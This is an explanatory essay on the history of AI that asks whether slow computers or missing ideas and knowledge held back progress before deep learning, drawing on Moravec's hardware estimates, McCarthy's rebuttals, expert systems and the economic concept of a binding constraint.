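# Was Computing Power the Binding Constraint on AI Before Deep Learning?

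## What it means for computing power to be the binding constraint

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a field of research in 1956, when a small group of mathematicians and engineers met for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Several founders expected machines to match a person's general intelligence within a generation. For more than fifty years the results fell far short. Programs came to play excellent chess and give useful advice in a few narrow trades, but they mostly could not recognise the objects in an ordinary photograph, which a small child does without effort.

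People still disagree about why progress in AI took so long. One explanation is that computers were too slow. Another is that researchers lacked the right ideas, or hadn't put enough knowledge into their programs. Some people combine these explanations, arguing that slow computers kept researchers from finding the methods that would have worked.

The history seems to support opposite answers. In 2012 AlexNet won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. It was a neural network, a program made of layers of simple units whose connection strengths it learns from examples. Its design was much like that of networks from 1989, but it ran on far faster hardware, which suggests that earlier networks had lacked compute, meaning the amount of calculation done or available. But in the 1980s governments and companies had already funded expensive machines built for AI, including the American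 Connection Machine and machines from Japan's Fifth Generation project. None of them produced general intelligence, which suggests that a shortage of compute was not what held AI back.

### Two ways to build an intelligent program

Most AI researchers of that time had no interest in neural networks. As Hooker (2020) recounts in *The Hardware Lottery*, the mainstream from the 1960s to the mid-1980s was symbolic AI, in which researchers wrote down knowledge and decision rules and the program reasoned from them step by step. The alternative is for the program to learn from data. The programmer supplies many examples, and the program adjusts itself until its answers fit them, which takes a great deal of arithmetic.

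Neural networks do that arithmetic by backpropagation. Each connection has a weight, which sets how strongly one unit influences the next. The program takes an example, such as a picture of a handwritten 7, and passes numbers forward through the layers until the last one gives an answer. It measures how far the answer is from the right one, then works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much the error would change if each weight changed a little. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. Training repeats this for all the examples, usually many times. Since every weight takes part in the calculation for every example, doubling both the number of weights and the number of examples roughly quadruples the arithmetic.

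Many of the dates below come from Hooker.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1956 | The Dartmouth workshop founds AI as a field |
| 1958 | Frank Rosenblatt presents the perceptron, a neural network with a single layer of learned weights |
| 1963–1988 | Researchers invent backpropagation, then reinvent it twice |
| 1982 | Fukushima and Miyake publish an early convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position of an image; Japan starts the Fifth Generation project |
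| 1985 | The Connection Machine appears |
| 1989 | Yann LeCun and colleagues use backpropagation to train a convolutional network on handwritten digits |
| 1990s | Support vector machines, a rival kind of classifier, displace neural networks in much of machine learning |
| 1997 | IBM's Deep Blue beats the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov |
| 2000s | Researchers begin to train neural networks on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips built to draw images that perform many simple calculations in parallel |
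| 2012 | AlexNet wins its contest |

### Counting compute

Researchers measure total computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. They mostly measure the speed of older machines in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. Anders Sandberg, commenting alongside the economist Robin Hanson (1998) in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, warned that a machine's MIPS rating varies with the benchmark and the type of chip, so most estimates will be accurate only to the nearest power of ten.

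*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates how much computation was used to train milestone machine learning systems. Between 1952 and 2010, the amount rose from about 3×10⁴ to 2×10¹⁴ FLOP, doubling about every 21 months, roughly the pace at which chips improved. After 2010, the doubling time fell to about six months. The earlier trend rests on only 19 systems, but the rise was nearly seven billionfold, so the growth would be enormous even if the estimates were far off. Even if each operation took only one instruction, 2×10¹⁴ operations would take more than six years on a 1 MIPS machine and a little over three weeks on a 100 MIPS personal computer, a good one for 1997.

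### Relaxing one input at a time

None of this growth shows that compute held AI back. The idea of a binding constraint comes from economics. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) developed it for poor countries whose governments face many faults and can repair only a few. The paper proposed ranking each fault by how much people would gain if the government eased that fault slightly. If a constraint does not bind, easing it slightly brings no gain. The size of a fault is a poor guide to this gain. For example, a country may tax foreign borrowing very heavily, but abolishing the tax would do almost nothing if local firms have no projects worth borrowing for.

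In AI, the binding constraint at a given date is the input whose increase, with the others held fixed, would have improved results most at that time. The inputs are compute, methods, data, encoded knowledge and researchers' time. Compute and good ideas have no common unit, so economists compare percentages. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use the elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when one input rises by 1% and the rest stay fixed. By this standard, what matters is how much better the AI of 1970 would have been with faster computers, not how slow the computers of 1970 look today.

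The answer depends heavily on whether one input can stand in for another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for this. With equal weight on the two inputs, compute K and research effort L, it reads

F = (½Kʳ + ½Lʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

F is the effective amount of research, and σ (sigma) measures how easily one input replaces the other. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ is 0, more of one input alone adds nothing. Suppose a laboratory has four units of each input, with L standing for its know-how. All the numbers in this example are invented.

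| Compute | Know-how | Result if either can replace the other (σ very large) | Result if each partly needs the other (σ = ½) | Result if each is useless without the other (σ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 6 | 5.3 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 5.3 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 400 | 4 | 202 | 7.9 | 4 |

If compute and methods can replace each other, a laboratory with poor methods can compensate by using more compute, and a hundred times the compute multiplies the result by fifty. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is one half, the same increase in compute does not quite double the result. If σ is zero, the increase has no effect.

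When σ = 0, the order in which the inputs grow affects which one historians see as the bottleneck. Suppose the laboratory doubles its compute in 1985 and its know-how in 1995. The result doesn't change in 1985 but doubles in 1995, so everyone concludes that know-how had been the bottleneck. If the order had been reversed, they would have concluded that it was compute. Looking back from eight units of each, halving either input reduces the result to 4, so someone who calls compute the bottleneck and someone who calls know-how the bottleneck are both right. The one-at-a-time definition also fails at the starting point, because increasing either input alone yields no gain.

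Real research is unlikely to be that strict, but many people who have looked at the history think it leans that way. Hooker invokes the "Anna Karenina principle", named after Tolstoy's line about unhappy families, under which an effort fails if any one of the many things it needs is missing. *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, a post on the Progress Forum, asks what could have brought AlexNet ten years earlier and struggles to name any one thing. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) writes of "weak links". A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones points out that people now have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive.

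### Running a method and searching for one

A shortage of computing power can hold back research in two ways. A running constraint stops researchers from running a method they already know at a useful size. A search constraint stops them from running enough trials to find a method that works. Suppose that one training run takes three days, and that a team needs 200 runs, most of them failures, to find a good design. Any team can wait three days for a run, but the 600 days needed for the whole search could well be an obstacle, especially if funders conclude after the first hundred failures that the approach is hopeless. A machine a hundred times faster would complete the search in six days.

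In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, the pseudonymous essayist gwern describes the search constraint as a Catch-22. Existing supercomputers could have run impressive demonstrations years earlier if someone had known the right techniques, but finding those techniques would have taken many failed runs on the same supercomputers.

Economists who study AI research today make a similar distinction. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates training compute from experimental compute, a shortage of which may hold back research even when there are plenty of researchers. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that the training runs that produced released models took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and over slightly later periods 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor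 MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, generating data and models that were never released. These are shares of spending, and the shares of actual computation may differ because experiments tend to leave hardware idle more often than final runs do.

Nobody can make the same comparison for 1985. Sevilla and colleagues counted only the final run of each system because researchers generally did not report how much computing they had used on trials, according to Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a summary of the same work. Their long historical series therefore provides evidence about the running constraint but very little about the search constraint.

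A search also takes researchers' time, not only machine time. A commenter in the forum thread *Implementing old methods more vigorously is more or less exactly what got modern deep learning started* argues that thinking up experiments, writing the code and analysing the results take longer than waiting for the runs, and suspects that researchers in 2008 with today's hardware would still have needed many years to reach GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. If so, faster machines relieve only part of the search constraint, because the rest is a shortage of researchers' time.

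### Whose computer?

"The compute available" at a given date could mean the machine on an ordinary researcher's desk or the largest machine in the world, and the gap between them was huge. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, estimated that a typical AI program had about 1 MIPS in both 1960 and 1990. Computers became far cheaper, but the budget for each one shrank just as fast, from $10 million in the 1960s to a few thousand dollars in the 1990s. By 1997 a personal computer provided over 100 MIPS. The largest experimental supercomputers of 1998 reached a few million MIPS, tens of thousands of times more, but Moravec thought their owners were unlikely to use them for AI.

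Hanson asked why, if progress depends on the speed of the typical researcher's machine, we shouldn't fire most of the researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered with a small model. A thousand researchers with ordinary workstations, whose power per dollar doubles every year, would have machines fast enough for human-level AI in year 20. Ten researchers with the same total budget would have them in year 14. But he did not believe that ten people could get through enough trial and error in that time, because many contributions depend on luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". So even in Moravec's defense of the importance of compute, progress also depended on the number of researchers.

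Hanson replied that the model lacked a production function, a formula for the rate of successful trials given a number of MIPS and a number of researchers. Whitfill and Wu have since tried to fit one to 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they measured compute as a plain quantity, σ was 2.58, which means that researchers and compute easily replace each other. When they measured it as the number of experiments a firm could run near the size of its largest models, σ was about zero, which means that each input is useless without the other. The data are rough, and for lack of better figures they assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. If the estimate depends this much on how compute is measured for four well-documented companies, there is little hope of calculating σ for the laboratories of 1985.

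### Three tests

Rougher tests are possible, though, and each of them changes one input while leaving the others more or less alone.

One test is to run a program from, say, 1989 on modern hardware without changing the method. If it does far better at a larger size, it was held back by a running constraint. If it only finishes sooner with the same mistakes, it lacked something else. The test also has to account for data, because a larger network usually needs more examples, and those may not have existed in 1989.

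One test is to try a technique discovered later using only the computing power available in the earlier period. Good results would mean that there was a hardware overhang: the machines of the day could have supported much better results than people were getting from them. That would be evidence against a running constraint but not against a search constraint, since people may have needed thousands of runs on fast machines to find the technique. A fair test also has to fit the training into the old computing budget, because running a finished network takes far less calculation than training one. For example, the *'AI hardware' directory* on gwern's website lists a 2026 project that runs a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on a Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982, but this does not show that the machine could have trained it.

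Some AI projects had far more compute than usual. Examples are chess, to which computer companies lent their best machines for the prestige, and the AI machines of the 1980s. These cases come closest to the definition of a binding constraint, because compute jumped while methods stayed roughly the same. But it is hard to know whether the amount of useful compute jumped too. Economists have the same problem with schooling. Average schooling in the developing world rose from two years in 1950 to seven in 2010 without raising incomes on average, and Santos and Hani, in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, point to evidence that much of it taught children very little. Similarly, Hooker notes that the designers of the Connection Machine and the Fifth Generation computers favoured the logic languages of symbolic AI, which suited neural networks badly. Even when the extra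 compute was usable, a disappointing result refutes only the claim that compute alone was missing, because a laboratory that also lacked know-how would have had the same result.

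## The view that computers were too slow

In the early 1970s, Hans Moravec, a student at Stanford, worked on programs that estimate depth from pairs of images. The laboratory's mainframe, a PDP-10, was far too slow to do this in real time. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled concluding that the machine must be even further from doing the work of a whole nervous system. He became the best-known advocate of the view that computing power determines how fast AI advances.

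### The eye measured in PDP-10s

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) tried to estimate how much computing power AI lacked. He began with vision, because physiologists knew roughly what the first layers of nerve cells behind the eye do. Each layer applies one simple operation, such as finding edges or detecting motion, to every point of the image. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated the image as a million pixels. He estimated that the visual cortex is a thousand times as thick as the layer of cells that performs one operation, so he counted a thousand operations per image. The eye handles about ten images a second, so his estimate for the visual system was 10,000 operations per second, each covering a million pixels.

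On a PDP-10, a carefully hand-written program needed at least 10 seconds to apply one such operation to a picture of 256 × 256 pixels. A million-pixel picture is about sixteen times larger and would take 160 seconds. Matching one second of human vision would take 10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million seconds, or about eighteen days.

Moravec then cut his estimate by a factor of ten, because a program might not need to apply every operation to every part of every picture, and a general-purpose computer can exploit this better than fixed nerves can. He rounded the result to 100,000 PDP-10s. This assumed programs written in machine language. In interpreted Lisp, which was easier to write, the same work would take 10 to 100 times as many machines.

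He also estimated the capacity of the whole brain. If 40 billion neurons can each switch on or off a thousand times a second, the brain can generate 40 trillion bits of new information per second. He estimated that a PDP-10 could generate at most 27 million, so the brain's rate was about 1.5 million times higher. Both estimates assume that the brain uses its neurons efficiently. If evolution left the brain inefficient, a well-designed program could match it with less computing power.

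### "With enough power anything will fly"

Moravec compared AI with the history of flight. Birds, bats and insects had proved that flight was possible long before any engineer managed it. He argued that flight is extremely hard to achieve with a weak engine, as in Samuel Langley's steam-powered aircraft, but that even a roof shingle will fly with a strong enough one. Engineers can then learn about lift and turbulence by flying bad aeroplanes, which is much quicker than working out the perfect aeroplane from first principles. He thought that AI researchers were stuck with the slower method.

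He went further, writing that "there are known brute force solutions to most AI problems". Researchers couldn't run them on existing machines, so they spent years looking for methods that needed less computation, which might not exist. With faster machines they could have tried rival schemes and compared the results.

The view that computers were too slow could mean that researchers already knew the solutions but couldn't run them (a running constraint), or that they needed fast machines to find out which schemes worked (a search constraint). The first claim is much harder to defend, and John McCarthy called it "simply false" in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). Chess has a simple brute-force method, which is to examine every line of play as far ahead as time allows. But it is hard to name a program from 1976 that, given enough time, would have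 recognised a cup in any photograph.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

In his 1976 essay, Moravec also acknowledged that computers had improved tenfold every five years since the early days of AI, but that the results were "embarrassingly sparse". Over twenty years, that rate gives a ten-thousandfold improvement. If AI's main constraint had been compute, an increase that large should have achieved something. His only answer at the time was that the remaining gap in computing power was still enormous.

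Moravec (1998) gave a better answer in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, arguing that AI researchers had never received the improvement in computing power. He argued that typical AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, while computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful. The table follows his account, except for the PDP-10's price, which comes from his 2004 recollections.

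| Period | Typical machine in AI research | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s | IBM 704 | As much as a supercomputer of 1998 | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | PDP-1 and PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | About $1 million | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | About 1 MIPS |
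| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

The causes were mostly financial. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the US government funded AI in case it suddenly succeeded. By 1970 the field looked unpromising, and military support fell sharply as the Vietnam War ended, so laboratories kept their ageing machines. Funding recovered somewhat in the early 1980s, but more groups now shared it, and researchers liked having their own computers. Moravec also blamed habit and a belief among researchers that 1 MIPS should have been plenty.

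After 1990 researchers no longer had a reason to buy cheaper machines, so they began to benefit from faster chips. The power available to individual programs doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998. In the same years programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive vehicles across the country.

Moravec matched computer vision tasks to the computing speeds they require. At 1 MIPS a program can track a white line, at 10 MIPS it can follow a complicated grey patch, and at 100 MIPS it can follow a road. He put finding objects in clutter at 10,000 MIPS, because existing programs could do it in about an hour at 10 MIPS. This last case is a clear running constraint, because the method worked but was too slow for a robot to use.

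Speed also changed which methods were worth using. The best programs were finely hand-crafted at 1 MIPS, but at 100 MIPS a program could compare so many possibilities that it set its own parameters better than an overworked programmer could. Programs for reading printed text made this change, from hand-built detectors for parts of letters in the late 1980s to later programs that learned unusual typefaces from examples.

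The training figures from Sevilla and colleagues complicate the account of a 1-MIPS limit. The compute used to train milestone learning systems doubled every 21 months for thirty years, a factor of more than 100,000, which is about as fast as computers in general improved. Both accounts could be true, because Sevilla and colleagues measured total computation, which also rises when someone leaves a slow machine running for days. If researchers did this, a determined one could sometimes get around the 1-MIPS limit.

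### A speed for the brain

In 1998 Moravec based his estimate for the brain on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and motion about ten million times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He predicted that cheap machines would reach this speed in the 2020s.

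Moravec's earlier forecast was much bolder. In 1976 he estimated that $1 million would buy a thousand small computers, each somewhat weaker than a PDP-10. He expected prices to fall a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the next five. By 1986 the same money would then buy the equivalent of a million of these computers, putting human equivalence within reach. He repeated the ten-year figure in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, his 1978 version of the argument. By his later account, AI researchers were still using 1-MIPS machines in 1986.

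Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain also rose, from 10¹² operations per second in the 1970s to 10¹³ in the mid-1980s and 10¹⁴ in the late 1990s. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already fast enough by the 1970s estimate.

The later hardware forecast has held up well. Steven Ponce's chart of graphics card data put the best value in 2022 at over 50 billion FLOP per second per dollar. That is about 5×10¹³ FLOP per second for $1,000, half of Moravec's target. Epoch AI estimated that the performance of AI chips per dollar grows by about 49% a year, which would close that gap in less than two years. The comparison somewhat overstates the hardware's performance, because graphics cards reach such speeds only on work that they can split into many identical pieces.

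The figure for the brain is much less certain. Anders Sandberg, commenting alongside Hanson, pointed out that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Scaling by neurons instead of volume would give 1 to 10 million MIPS. But when Sandberg counted signals between groups of cells in the cortex, he got 10 billion MIPS. Moravec defended scaling by volume, arguing that evolution could build two small neurons as easily as one large one. A researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who consulted more than 30 experts, later judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to match the brain.

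Even an exact figure would give only a speed, and a fast computer also needs a program. The largest models at the end of Sevilla and colleagues' series, in 2022, took about 8×10²³ FLOP to train. A machine running at Moravec's brain speed would need about 250 years for that. Moravec foresaw part of this problem. He expected manufacturers to train robots' programs on supercomputers a thousand times faster than the robots' own machines, which would cut the 250 years to three months. But somebody would still have had to know what to train. Moravec argued that evolution had produced intelligence by trial and error, in at most about 10¹⁸ "survival experiments", so engineers could do it too. That is a reason to expect success eventually, but it gives little indication of how long the search would take once the machines were fast enough.

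### Sutton, Hinton and Albanie

Several later writers made influential arguments like Moravec's. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computation had been the most effective by a large margin. In Sutton's account, researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first, but progress then stalls and a method that relies on large amounts of search or learning overtakes the program. In a speech recognition competition that the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical programs that did much more calculation.

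Sutton argues that research projects usually end before researchers can benefit from better hardware, so they plan as if compute were constant. In that case, building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. If Moravec was right that most AI researchers had only about 1 MIPS for decades, their compute really was constant, and writing rules by hand was a sensible choice for the machines they had.

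But Sutton's lesson is mainly about which methods win in the long run, so it doesn't settle what held AI back in a given year. By his account, hand-built knowledge proved a waste of effort once computing power was plentiful and researchers had found a way to use it well. Finding a way to use it took research as well as hardware.

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to popularise backpropagation in the 1980s, later said that neural networks had lacked computing power, data and know-how at the same time. Most machine learning researchers had abandoned backpropagation by the late 1990s. According to Hinton, computers had been thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets (collections of examples with the right answers attached) hundreds of times too small. In another version of his list the factors are millions and thousands, so they are rough figures. He also said that researchers had started training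 with weights that were too small, which made the error signal fade as it passed back through the layers.

The most enthusiastic recent version of this view is in *Reflections on 2025*, a December essay by Samuel Albanie, who works on evaluating AI systems (Albanie, 2025). He calls the view the "Compute Theory of Everything" and traces it to Moravec. Albanie had spent months at Oxford designing specialised networks for computer vision. In early 2021 a simpler system beat them because its makers had used far more compute to train it. He now expects the much larger machines of the next few years to bring further gains. His experience is good evidence that more compute can beat clever design, but by then researchers already had methods that kept improving with scale. It doesn't show whether anyone could have used such methods in 1976.

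### Does faster hardware cause progress?

The 1-MIPS period is better evidence than a steady trend would be, because computing power stayed flat for thirty years and then rose, and results seemed to improve after it did. But other things changed around 1990. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser that Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated in 1992, had 100 MIPS of special circuitry, but it had also learned from hundreds of hours of speech by thousands of volunteers, so speed alone doesn't explain its success. Causation can also run the other way, since promising results attract money for bigger machines.

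Hanson also objected that Moravec's examples of chess, vision, speech and handwriting came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they thought speed was the limit there. Those researchers chose problems where they thought the limit was how much a program knew, so progress on Moravec's examples reveals little about the problems they chose. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second "as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". When Hanson pressed him, he agreed that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received an enormous machine, but he maintained that under the conditions of 1998, computing power set the pace of progress. Two years later, in *Ripples and Puddles*, he allowed that the view that hardware was already sufficient could seem plausible for reasoning, but he called it "preposterous"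 for sensing.

Direct experiments are more convincing than historical trends. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) found in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* that computing power accounted for 49% to 94% of the variation in performance in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. Almost any two things that grow over time will be correlated, so the paper bases its causal claim mainly on tests by engineers in these fields. For example, US government weather forecasters can run a calculation for two hours instead of one to see how much a computer twice as fast would improve the forecast.

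In oil exploration, computing power limited the use of a method that was already known. In the late 1970s geophysicists had equations for how waves travel through rock, but computers were too slow to solve the full set for complex models. Three-dimensional modelling became possible by 1982. With it, about 70% of wells succeed, compared with 30% to 35% without it. AI had no such equations for recognising a face or understanding a sentence. Thompson and colleagues also noted that their figures for computing power implicitly include the changes in algorithms needed to use it, and a history of AI has to separate those changes out.

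### What the view predicts

If computers were simply too slow, an old learning program should do far better on a modern machine without any change to its method. Hinton also blamed small datasets, so running a 1989 network faster on its original data would not test his claim.

If this view is right, modern techniques should achieve little with only the computing power of an old machine. If they did well on 1 MIPS, solutions that need little computing power would have existed all along, despite Moravec's doubts in 1976.

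If computers were too slow, projects with unusually powerful ones should have pulled well ahead of the rest of AI. Chess fits this prediction, but the special AI machines of the 1980s are harder to explain. Defenders of the view have to say that the extra power was unusable or still insufficient. Danny Hillis, who designed the Connection Machine, said in an interview for Web of Stories that it was still thousands of times too slow for neural networks. The problem with this defence is that when the shortfall is a factor of a million, people can blame almost any failure on a lack of compute. Moravec's list of vision tasks is more useful because it gives the speed needed for each task in advance. He would have been wrong if nobody could get a 100-MIPS computer to follow a road.

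## The view that ideas and knowledge were missing

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) wrote in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* that the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". They allowed that existing computers might also be too slow, and have too little memory, to simulate many of the brain's higher functions. The group knew the hardware well, since one of the four proposers, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, had helped design the IBM 701, a large computer then in wide use.

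The Dartmouth proposal also gave a reason not to rely on faster computers alone. If a program can check whether an answer is right, it can in principle solve a problem by trying every possible answer in order. The proposal called this method inefficient and asked for a theory of how much calculation a problem needs.

Over the next thirty years, people who agreed with the proposal gave two accounts of what was missing. John McCarthy thought the field lacked fundamental ideas. Edward Feigenbaum and Douglas Lenat thought that most of the ideas were in place but that programs had too little knowledge.

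### McCarthy's answer to Moravec

McCarthy, Moravec's adviser at Stanford, answered the 1976 essay within three weeks. In his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, he saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day could produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. He also believed that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence "and perhaps human-level vision" if people programmed them well enough.

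Only the claim about a billion times the power bears directly on whether compute was the binding constraint in 1976, because it holds ideas fixed and raises compute. The claim about existing computers could be true because a good enough program for a PDP-10 was possible in principle, even if nobody was close to writing it. In that case, faster machines could still have been the most useful thing to give researchers. McCarthy partly agreed, conceding that the shortest path to AI "may well include" the million-fold increase that Moravec wanted.

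McCarthy also rejected Moravec's suggestion that neural nets must be a very good design because nearly all animals larger than a few cells have them. He replied that evolution cannot reach every design that an engineer can. If so, a better-designed intelligent machine might need much less computing speed than the brain has.

McCarthy kept to his view. Moravec recalled him joking that AI needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". In *Basic Questions*, a later set of questions and answers, McCarthy said he thought the computers of thirty years before had been fast enough, if only people had known how to program them. Moravec told Hanson in 1998 that McCarthy and others had passed this attitude on to generations of students, and that this was a minor reason AI had so little computing power.

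McCarthy's claim about existing machines is hard to disprove. Nobody can rule out that an undiscovered program would have made a 1976 computer intelligent, and people can blame almost any failure on a missing idea, just as they can blame it on computers being a million times too slow.

### A slow demonstration

McCarthy's best argument used Moravec's own numbers. At 160 seconds for each of a thousand operations, a PDP-10 would need 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, to completely process a picture of a million pixels. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. McCarthy expected the KL-10, a newer model, to take 32,000 seconds, just under nine hours. If anyone had known a brute-force method for vision, they could have run it overnight to get a description of everything in one photograph, but nobody had demonstrated this.

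Moravec's allowance for skipping unnecessary work strengthens the argument. He allowed a factor of 16, which McCarthy thought was too small, but even that cuts the time for one picture to less than three hours on the old machine and about 33 minutes on the new one.

This is good evidence against a running constraint on vision. A robot needs several images a second, so slow computers explain why robots couldn't see where they were going, but not why no program could make sense of a single photograph even when left to run overnight. Researchers did not know which thousand operations to apply. Storage was a difficulty, since a PDP-10 program could address only about 262,000 memory locations, but a programmer could have packed several pixels into each location or processed the picture in pieces.

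The argument is much weaker against a search constraint, because research takes many runs. Suppose researchers need 200 attempts to find the right operations, and test each attempt on 100 pictures to check that it works on more than one. At 32,000 seconds per picture, the search would occupy a KL-10 for about twenty years. Pictures of 256 × 256 pixels would cut this to a little over a year, which is still a long time to occupy a machine that a whole laboratory shares.

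A program that learned its operations from examples would have faced a similar problem. Running the calculation once on each of a thousand large pictures would have taken five years on the PDP-10 or one year on the KL-10, and training usually goes through the examples many times. So McCarthy had a good case that nobody knew a brute-force solution to vision, but he had not shown that researchers could have found one on the machines they had.

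### Power and knowledge

Marvin Minsky, who founded AI research at MIT with McCarthy, came to a similar view through different reasoning. In *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky and Papert (1971) described two strategies for improving a program. The "power" strategy is to find a general gain that helps with any subject, such as a new kind of computer or a better search method. The "knowledge" strategy is to find better ways to express and use particular facts, models and analogies. They preferred the knowledge strategy, largely because of their experience with theorem-proving programs. These programs did a presentable job with a small set of facts, but ground to an "exponential stop" as researchers relaxed the restrictions.

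They admitted that the contrast was a caricature and that nobody held either extreme position. Their contrast also differs from the one between compute and ideas, because it counts a clever new search algorithm as power.

Goldstein and Papert addressed hardware more directly in *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge* (1977), which grew out of a draft written with Minsky. They wrote that the field's fundamental difficulties were questions about how to represent large amounts of knowledge so that a program could use it, rather than hardware limits. They did see a need for more speed and memory, especially in vision and speech.

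Their example is the sentence "John tickled the girl with the feather". Most people assume that John used the feather to tickle her. If the sentence ends "with the funny nose" instead, even a five-year-old knows that the nose belongs to the girl. The grammar is the same in both cases, so the child relies on knowledge about feathers and noses. Running a program that lacks this knowledge a thousand times faster would not help it interpret the sentences correctly.

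Goldstein and Papert also argued that a very young child already has the necessary hardware, so later progress must come from acquiring knowledge. But by Moravec's 1976 estimate, the human brain was over a million times as powerful as a PDP-10. The example suggests that knowledge is the limit when hardware is plentiful, and AI laboratories couldn't assume that theirs was.

### The knowledge principle

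Feigenbaum had worked since 1965 on DENDRAL, a program that identifies the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), he concluded that a program's ability to solve problems comes mainly from a specialist's knowledge, and only secondarily from its inference method, the procedure it uses to reason from what it knows. He wrote that programs had to be "knowledge-rich, even if they are methods-poor". He argued that human expertise doesn't seem to come from a generally powerful way of thinking either, since a chess master is unlikely to be an expert algebraist as well.

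His group illustrated this with MYCIN, an expert system for infectious disease. An expert system is a program that reasons from rules that specialists supplied and engineers typed in. The group removed MYCIN's medical rules, kept its reasoning procedure and added 55 rules about the lungs. The resulting program, PUFF, could diagnose lung disorders. Changing the rules had moved the program's competence to another branch of medicine, even though its reasoning method stayed the same.

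That works only if someone can supply the rules. Feigenbaum acknowledged that an expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing", but he thought an engineer could uncover this private knowledge by taking the expert through many specific cases. This is plausible for a lung specialist's knowledge, but much less so for recognising a cup, which people can do but can't explain in enough detail to program.

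Lenat and Feigenbaum stated the idea formally in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987) as the Knowledge Principle, which holds that a system is highly competent primarily because of the specific knowledge it can use, including facts, models and rules of thumb about its subject. They also hypothesized that intelligence needs no sophisticated reasoning method that researchers had yet to discover, which would leave little need for McCarthy's Newtons and Einsteins.

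Their main illustration was DENDRAL's search for every structure that could have the chemical formula C₂₀H₄₃N.

| Information added at each step | Candidate structures remaining |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| Valences, or how many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectrometer readings | 1,284,792 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
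| Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance readings | 1 |

They noted that one could perhaps build a machine with 43 million processors by 1995 to speed up a blind search by the same factor. But even in 1965, one could talk to the chemists who routinely solved such problems and write down what they knew.

The table somewhat overstates the value of knowledge. The first four sources of information together shorten the list only about fortyfold, and the last shortens it by a factor of about a million. But the rules in that last source interpret an additional laboratory measurement, so the program received new data about the molecule as well as new knowledge. On the other hand, the comparison favors the big machine, which could list all 43 million candidates but would still need a rule for telling which was right.

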